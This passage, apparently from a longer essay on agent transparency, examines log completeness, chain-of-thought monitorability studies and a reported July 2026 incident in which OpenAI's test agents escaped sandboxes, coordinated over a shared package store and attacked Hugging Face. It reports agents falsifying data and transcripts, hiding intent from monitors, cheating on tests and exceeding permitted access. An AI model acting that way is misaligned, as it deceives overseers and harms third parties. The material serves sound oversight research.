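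Nguyen chose these cases to illustrate transparency at its most intrusive, and most of them involve a published score with money or reputation attached, so they don't show that every log distorts the work it records. But the mechanism could easily carry over to AI agents, even though an agent has no career to protect. If a developer trains or selects agents by whether reviewers approve of their traces, the agents might drop good methods that reviewers find strange. The bad runs that remain could also be mostly those that reviewers miss, which would lower d even as the dashboard showed fewer problems.

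Nguyen doesn't want to abolish oversight, since experts can also misuse their freedom. He thinks close watching is most justified where the stakes are high and misconduct is likely, and where the expert's knowledge doesn't cover the whole task. A doctor knows more medicine than her patient but doesn't know what he wants from his life, so having to answer to him about that doesn't distort her work. An AI agent is often in the doctor's position. Only the buyer of the museum tickets could judge whether nonrefundable tickets were acceptable to her, and she was entitled to an explanation in terms she understood.

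Nguyen also distinguishes two reasons why oversight goes wrong. Some overseers lack the expertise, and others have it but no time to use it, like a scientist who now runs the company. On a dashboard the two may look the same, because both approve a run after a glance. A free afternoon would help the scientist, but the shop owner could spend all week on the trace and still miss the access check.

### Willingness to be watched, and a track record

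There is still a good argument that openness can justify trust when the observer can't judge what she sees. A diner who knows nothing about food hygiene may reasonably prefer a restaurant with a glass wall between the tables and the kitchen, because she supposes that a dirty restaurant would have put up a brick one. Similarly, a vendor that opens its agents' records to everyone shows that it isn't afraid of what people might find. If it also has a long history of satisfied customers, a user seems to have good evidence for trusting its agents without judging a single step.

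A vendor's willingness to open its records can be good evidence that it is careful. Suppose 90% of careful vendors would open their records but only 30% of careless ones would. Openness then triples the odds that a vendor is careful, which would take a buyer from 95% confidence to about 98.3%. If careless vendors are just as willing, she learns nothing from it. So openness is evidence to the extent that a careless vendor would risk exposure, and there is no such risk if nobody who looks could recognise carelessness. A glass wall onto a restaurant's kitchen is evidence of good practice because some diners have worked in kitchens. The buyer needn't be able to judge the record herself, but the vendor must expect that somebody with access can, and that this person would speak up.

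People decide what an AI agent's software logs, so willingness to be watched is evidence about the company and only indirectly about the agent. That evidence weakens once the law or the market makes every company keep the same logs, although the logs may still deter misconduct and help investigators. A company can also choose which records to disclose, and thousands of pages of routine tool calls are less likely to embarrass it than a list of complaints.

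A track record is usually better evidence, because it can bear on the agent directly. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 independent tasks without a failure only about 5% of the time, so 300 successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But Jacovi and Miller point out that past results support trust only if they represent the cases to come and measure what the person cares about. Past results don't represent the cases to come if the next task is unlike the earlier ones, if the vendor has swapped the model, or if the agent behaves well only while little is at stake. O'Neill mentions embezzlers and con artists who cultivate trust before they breach it, and their track records are excellent until then.

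Above all, the user has to find out when the agent fails. A record can help with this even if she understands none of its technical content. It gives her the total number of runs, so the vendor can't show her only the successes, and she can compare the outcomes she knows about with that total. This works well for museum tickets, since she will discover a bad booking at the door. The shop owner could likewise list every change her coding agent made this year and count how many led to a complaint. Customers do complain about missing delivery dates, but they rarely find out that a stranger has read their order, so her count would miss most failures of that kind.

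## Whether the record is complete and the stated reasoning is real

The argument from a clean record assumes that the record of an agent's runs is complete and true. Truth means different things for different entries in a trace. "Purchase: two adults, Saturday 14:00" is true if the purchase took place. "The museum's own site may be cheaper, but this will do" is true, in the sense an observer cares about, if that consideration influenced what the agent did next. Software can copy both lines perfectly even if neither is true.

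### How a log and events come apart

A log of actions can mislead even when each entry accurately records what the agent's software received. Suppose the ticket agent sends its purchase request and the connection drops before the reseller replies. The log records an error. The agent tries again, and the order goes through. The log now shows one failed purchase and one successful one, but if the first request reached the reseller, the user's card was charged twice.

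Many logging tools hold entries in memory and send them in batches, so a crash during a run can destroy the last few, which are often the ones an investigator most wants. Some tools also shorten long entries, so a warning on page 40 of a contract may be missing from the log even though the agent read it.

Logs kept inside the agent's own application also miss what other processes on the machine do, and work can continue after the trace ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a simulation in which a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for fixing failed code checks. Astra gave the helper more permissions than the job needed, switched off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. A careful reader of that trace could see the permissions but not what the helper later did with them, which would be in the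 helper's own logs, if it had any.

The log entry most users read is the final answer, which is the agent's own report of its work. A log can prove that the agent wrote "all tests pass" but not that the tests pass. OpenAI says most of the misaligned behaviour it sees is low in severity, such as overstating confidence or claiming success too readily. When it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitoring model flagged 13.62% of Astra's runs at the two lowest severity levels, compared with 19.46% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure measures how often the models misreport their work, because the flags also cover other behaviour and the monitor can be wrong.

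Asking an agent what it did doesn't always produce a truthful answer. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated false claims to a human or held back corrections. A false claim about tests is often easier to catch, because the test program's own output may be a few entries earlier in the trace, but the reader has to look there and understand it.

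### What a tamper-evident log proves

Engineers can protect a log against later changes by making it tamper-evident. A common method uses a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. The logging software computes a fingerprint for each entry from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint n = H(fingerprint n−1, entry n)

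Changing €44 to €22 in the sixth entry of the museum run changes that entry's fingerprint and all later ones. An outside party with a copy of the last fingerprint can then see that it no longer matches. Without that copy, whoever controls the whole log could make the change and recompute the fingerprints without being detected. The agent must therefore be unable to alter the stored entries or the outside fingerprints. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that stores its logs doesn't meet this condition.

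A log that passes the tamper check contains every entry the logging software received up to the last outside fingerprint, unaltered and in the order received. It may still lack an entry for something the agent did, and the actions it records may be harmful. An unaltered entry can also be false, like the coding agent's report that it had removed a duplicate security check.

Completeness needs different measures. One is to send every action of a certain kind through a checkpoint that records it before letting it proceed. If only the checkpoint holds the details of a payment card, the agent can't pay with that card without leaving an entry. The guarantee fails if the agent can bypass the checkpoint. In another of OpenAI's simulated tasks, an application rejected a change to its list of members, and Astra made the change in the underlying database without asking. A log of requests to the application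 would probably have shown only the rejection.

The other measure is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps, as bookkeepers reconcile accounts with bank statements. The museum visitor could find the double charge this way without knowing anything about software. But few actions leave such a record. If an agent reads a private file it should not have opened, for example, there may be nothing to compare the log with.

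### Why written reasoning can be informative

Even a perfect log of an agent's stated reasoning contains only text that a model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions. But there is a good argument that on hard tasks the text has to contain some of the reasoning the model actually uses. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

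Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. For each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers, and a lower layer can use a higher layer's result only after the model writes it out as a token and reads it back. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text, much as a person multiplying two long numbers needs paper. Korbak and colleagues describe text used this way as working memory, and say people can usually read it because models learn from human writing and tend to use words the way humans do.

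The paper distinguishes this need to think out loud from a tendency to do so. A model may write down its reasons for an easy choice out of habit, without needing to, and this can still help an observer. Reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for their final answers, so training doesn't directly push them to make their reasoning look respectable, and they have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI told an agent to make a half-finished program pass all its tests. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

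Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. A developer might, for instance, go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability drops during training. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that reading the reasoning makes a model safe. A model could write harmless reasoning and leave out the incriminating part, and some dangerous actions may take very little thought.

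### What models leave out

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard knowledge tests and added a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a stated opinion, a visual pattern, metadata and information presented as improperly obtained. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this design and repeats the study on other models.

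Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so greater length was not evidence that a model had disclosed the hint. The researchers also rewarded models in training for picking wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, adds that these models often made up a justification for the wrong answer.

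Young's own test covered 12 open-weight models and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so Anthropic's figures don't apply to reasoning models in general. The rates also depend on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search can't establish that, because a short answer to a multiple-choice question need not mention a hint. But someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of these influences.

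Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a reasonable objection to the test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. A model that reads "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" might look harder for arguments in favour of B and then report those arguments honestly. According to Exame, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful on other measures. The experiments used fairly small models, with three to eight billion parameters, so they are better evidence that the test can mislead than of how often it misleads with large models.

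METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raises a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, not as the model's account of itself. A model can switch its answer to B without a scratchpad, so it is unsurprising that its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint. METR therefore tried hints that were hard to use. When a model needed written reasoning to use a hint, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so.

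These results suggest that written reasoning is better evidence about complicated plans than about simple influences. Many everyday worries about agents concern simple influences. A "bestseller" badge on the reseller's page could sway the ticket agent without the agent needing to reason in writing, and an applicant's name could similarly sway an agent that screens job candidates. The trace might then show sensible reasons for a choice that the badge or the name had caused.

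### Measuring monitorability

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a monitor can use an agent's reasoning to predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI's researchers have largely stopped asking whether the reasoning is faithful in every detail. The paper's example is a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor who knows the multiplication table can follow the reasoning despite the missing step.

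The result also depends on the reader. The monitors in OpenAI's evaluations are capable language models, so a good score doesn't mean that the shop owner could have spotted the cheating.

In its basic form, the main metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it leaves alone. This is d(1 − f) in the earlier notation, where d and f are the rates of flagging bad and good runs. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

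OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports on 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some introduced a hint and checked whether the monitor could detect its effect. Others had the monitor identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or predict something measurable about the output. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and in almost every setting monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability did not decline meaningfully during two large training runs, although OpenAI warned that it might in much larger ones.

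OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions about what they had done. This helped, but mostly because of what the models wrote while reasoning about the questions. Their answers alone helped less, and OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming with users. Someone who questions an agent through a chat window sees only the answers.

These measurements are easy to get wrong. Guan and colleagues found that an apparent drop in the monitor's score on a test of deliberate underperformance came from random noise. The original method kept every problem on which an instruction seemed to change the model's behaviour, even when the change was due to chance, and then penalised the monitor for missing an effect that didn't exist. The new method uses some of the runs to select problems and the rest to score the monitor. With this method, the later stages of training had too few valid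 cases to report.

### When graders read the reasoning

The case for reading an agent's reasoning depends on how the developer trained the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can read the reasoning and marks down an attempt in which the model wrote "I'll fake the test result," the model can raise its score either by not faking results or by faking them without writing that it will.

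OpenAI found something similar in its 2025 research. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company reported that optimising the reasoning directly did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could "cause a model to hide its intent". It advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their leading models. In 2026 it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had both accidentally let graders see the reasoning.

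*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures. An error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger problem should have taken one person a few hours. It adds that Anthropic's safety case relied little on the reasoning, so protecting it wasn't a priority.

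The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built an automated scanner to search its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also had access to the reasoning, which well-informed outsiders had been unable to tell.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's claim that accidentally grading the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning did little harm. OpenAI had shown that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence and wrote that it removed about 80% of the concern raised by the disclosure.

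The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. Redwood imagines that in 0.1% of those, the model mentioned a dangerous goal and the grader marked it down. That would be about 15 runs in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind. It also says that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

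Showing the reasoning to more people could create similar pressure. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should let users see it and report problems. They made no recommendation, because complaints might lead companies to train models to produce reasoning that merely looks safe. A well-meaning vendor could easily do this if a dashboard showed customers a stream of odd or alarming thoughts.

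### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In early 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still offered some reassurance about these worries. It presented the models' inability to shape their reasoning on request as good for safety, since a model that can't shape its reasoning will probably have trouble hiding anything in it.

Astra can often control the form of its written reasoning. Researchers gave models questions along with an instruction about that form, such as avoiding certain words. OpenAI reports that, among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. A reader could not have worked out from that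 text how Astra reached it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported on the day of Astra's release that monitorability had fallen. Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty, and the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol narrowed when both models wrote more. The gap remained in two test environments, where a planted influence changed Astra's answers but its reasoning gave what the system card calls "an independent-looking rationale". Plausible reasons can also mislead the reader. Exame reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a reviewing model missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

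By contrast, Astra was easier to monitor than its predecessor when the monitor saw only its actions. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's final answers mentioning the planted influence more often, and partly to Astra being worse at hiding a violation in its output.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argues that most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety limits less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text, which fits the argument about working memory. But the same system card reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so fewer tasks now require it to reason in writing. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways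 of showing that its models are aligned, and promises details later.

Accidental grading doesn't seem to explain the change. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. In a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this kind of control. They also found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base models predict text better, and after some changes in architecture. They acknowledge that both abilities are indirect measures of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

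Some outsiders worry most about the architectural changes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, allowing more steps before the model has to write anything down. The experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until models no longer needed readable reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

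AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of models. A customer who has learned to rely on an agent's reasoning therefore has a new reason to ask which model it runs on, because an update that makes the agent better at its job may also make its reasoning less informative.

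## Reading the record of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's systems had stored nearly everything the agents wrote, including the raw chains of thought that customers never see. The people who could open this record also knew a lot about how agents misbehave. Few observers of an agent will ever have better access or more expertise.

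The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them, each in its own sandbox, an environment that should cut a program off from the internet and from other agents. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a store of software packages that the sandboxes shared. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded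 four private code repositories.

Many agents assumed that the test's automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They put days of work into getting past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

People at OpenAI saw parts of this behaviour several times before they understood it. The table follows the company's own account.

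| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
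| 5 July | After the package store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew of. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

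On 27 June, the responders started from a network scan and worked out that agents in a test were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They could follow the record, but they apparently didn't judge what it showed to be serious enough to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't say why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning and almost no verbatim reasoning from the models. One plausible explanation is that an agent probing a network in a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. Signs of cheating were also common. METR's investigators later examined the part of the package store that held the July message board and estimated that over 90% of the non-message entries related to agents cheating on cybersecurity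 tasks. Responders who see that much cheating may not treat one more case as a warning.

OpenAI explains its response in early July by saying that the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not then know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. But the responders of 27 June had identified the board a week earlier, and another team had seen agents using one in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. It would be more accurate to say that one team had seen agents online, because the company's account doesn't show that this knowledge reached anyone who could stop the tests. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising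 it can take people from several specialist teams.

The staff who did act on 5 July treated the problem as a software fault and repaired the software. On 8 July, agents were again leaving messages for one another, this time by a different route. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, an internal research model not meant for release, during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. The repair did nothing about the model's tendency to look for other channels.

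All three alerts at OpenAI came from ordinary monitoring of computer systems: a network scan, a crash, and odd requests to an internal service. None came from anyone reading what the agents had written, although their reasoning was often blunt. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read chains of thought, but it had used them mostly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research tests like this one.

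Two OpenAI employees seem to have noticed this gap months before the attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes part of a New York Times report that they emailed executives, worried that nobody was appropriately monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, and the employees told the Times that the company added no security measures. The employees are anonymous, but the Times had seen messages in which they raised the concern, so the warning itself is fairly well documented.

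### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed early signals or failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, writing that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses, if it had been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

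Agents began using the July message board about two and a half days before they first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server, and they wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing. A capable model that read those chains of thought would probably have flagged some of them, plausibly before the agents obtained the data.

But OpenAI is describing how a monitor would have performed on an incident whose details it already knew. It doesn't report how often the same monitor raises false alarms. If OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, responders have to find the real incident among 200 false alarms. No outsider has confirmed the claim either. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope.

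A page to the security team also has to lead to action. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an alert reached people and they let the run continue. Under a new procedure meant to fix this, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is a false alarm. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

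This rule may well be more valuable than the earlier warning. The responders in June had traced the scan to real activity by agents, so they could hardly have called it a false alarm. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run whether or not they understood what the agents were doing. But the rule depends on a low rate of false alarms, because people who have paused 50 experiments for nothing may be quick to dismiss the next flag.

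### How long the record would take to read

After the attack, OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra (a co-author of the vault problem) and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made three two-day visits to OpenAI. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of those entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

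METR says that the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. OpenAI kept more exact figures out of the published report, so any estimate of the reading time needs an assumption. Suppose the average transcript had 2 million tokens, and that a token is about three-quarters of a word:

- 1,300 transcripts × 2 million tokens = 2.6 billion tokens, or about 2 billion words
- 2 billion words ÷ 250 words a minute = about 8 million minutes, or 130,000 hours
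- 130,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = about 65 years

The result is proportional to the assumed average, so 5 million tokens would mean about 160 years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. At 100,000 words a novel, that is a billion words, which is half the estimate above but the same order of magnitude. A reading speed of 250 words a minute is generous, because it suits ordinary prose and much of a trace is code and program output.

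On the same assumptions, one transcript takes 100 hours to read. If the three investigators had done nothing but read for six ten-hour days, they would have finished fewer than two of the 1,300 transcripts. That is about 0.14% of the total (r in the earlier formula), far too little for a clean result to be strong evidence.

Reading the transcripts as the agents produced them would have been even harder. The agents wrote them in about six days, so keeping up would have taken around 900 people reading day and night, not far short of one reader per agent. The readers would also have needed to know which agents to follow. Most of the 1,300 transcripts come from agents that used the message board, and the investigators could only pick out those agents afterwards, from among tens of thousands of runs.

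Much of the text is also hard to understand. The first message on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because nothing in the target program used the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. Other agents understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks, but human readers needed a lot of surrounding context. METR also marks passages in the agents' reasoning that it could not understand.

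### How the investigators read it anyway

The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one directing many others, and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI eventually let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through 2.6 billion tokens would take six and a half minutes.

The investigators first described a behaviour they wanted to find, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or trying to warn a human. GPT-5.6 Sol then went through every transcript in chunks and listed the most relevant entries in each, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. The investigators ran twelve of these sweeps. For each one, an analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, sometimes sent further agents to read whole transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions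 with the most notable examples. The investigators read parts of these write-ups, many of the messages, and some chunks of transcripts, usually ones an analysis agent had picked out.

This reduced the record from billions of words to well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was still too much for the investigators to read in full. A thousand pages take about 27 hours to read at 400 words a page, and METR found the write-ups often hard to follow and poor at highlighting what mattered most. The investigators ran out of time to read much of the analysis from two of the twelve sweeps, one on large joint projects and one on how agents organised their teams, or from the final version of the sweep for attempts to evade security checks.

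Spot checks were difficult for the same reason the full reading was. To verify an analysis agent's claim about one message, an investigator had to know what the agent that wrote the message had been doing for hours before. METR says it had to defer substantially to the analysis agents. Albergotti quotes Greenblatt as saying he "semi-jokingly" called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

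The team did find a good way to check whether the transcripts were complete, which was to compare them with a second record, the message board. The transcripts alone could not have shown how much was missing. On its second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

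OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact step that produced them, and six more to a likely author. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches, and some broke off early. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified small parts. The falsifications METR found were all easy to spot, but it can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

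With the larger set, the investigators corrected some basic misunderstandings. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appears throughout the messages, referred to a stage of some joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed the work of hundreds of others.

### Three limits on what the AI readers found

METR gives three reasons to be cautious about an analysis that AI agents mostly carried out.

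The first is errors that nobody caught. An analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early draft of one figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A sweep for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which METR considers three to six real. The investigators could correct that count because ten cases are few enough to check by hand. When a sweep returned hundreds, as the one for participation in the attack did, they had to rely much more on the model's judgement. METR therefore expects that other errors remain.

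The missed data is the more worrying example. A reader can check an invented difference because it appears as a claim, but a figure with missing data looks as complete as any other.

The analysts may also have been biased, because GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board". This meant the other agents on the message board, most of which were taking part in the same attack.

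An investigator caught this one. But analysis agents selected and summarised most of the anecdotes METR published, and METR warns that these may make the agents they describe look better-intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were. Adding more analysis agents of the same kind might not help, since the second one made the problem worse.

METR's third concern is that the analysts may have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the incident and ran about 5% of the agents, so the investigators were in effect asking a model to report on copies of itself. The examples of slant look more like poor judgement than deceit. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed them.

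METR thinks that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found. It also says that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI readers. Both claims seem right. In that time, people could have read only one or two transcripts carefully, while the AI readers covered 1,300, though with errors.

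### A record that explained the attack but did not stop it

Investigators could reconstruct the attack in some detail from the record. They could identify the agent that started the main message board and the one that first posted working Hugging Face credentials there. They could also see participation rise from about a fifth of the board's active agents to over 90% on 11 July. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time.

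Combined records from OpenAI and Hugging Face also showed who was responsible, which neither company had worked out from its own logs. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, and its investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

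The chains of thought gave evidence of why the agents carried out the attack, which a log of actions could not. Even so, two groups of experts with access to the same record published different accounts of the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many of them already had a way to produce the answers and feared that the scorer would reject those answers. METR's account is better supported, because it quotes the agents' reasoning and explains why stolen answers would have been of little use to them.

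None of this helped Hugging Face at the time. The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not determine. It ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the rest. By then the record contained hundreds of agents' explanations of what they were doing, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the breach for another week. No agent reported the attack either, though a few considered alerting a human.

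The warning had been in OpenAI's records for even longer than that. When the company reviewed the training of its research model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one run. Anyone who had measured the rise at the time would have had a reason to delay the July tests. The record did not prevent this incident, but it may prevent a later one, because OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training runs.

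The incident was an extreme case. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and in its later experiments, giving the models the instructions and software it gives customers' agents made such attacks far rarer. Someone who uses one agent to book museum tickets can read the whole trace in a minute. Organisations that run thousands of agents are the ones that struggle to read their records, and they are also the most likely to cite those records as a reason for trust.

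One remedy is to let more people examine agents' traces. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish them. Outsiders have already found something that OpenAI's report seems to have left out. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like an attempt to map the network, but saw no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event. Its report does mention that date, but describes an agent using an exposed credential to look for a missing file.

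## Whether people who look at an agent's work notice its errors

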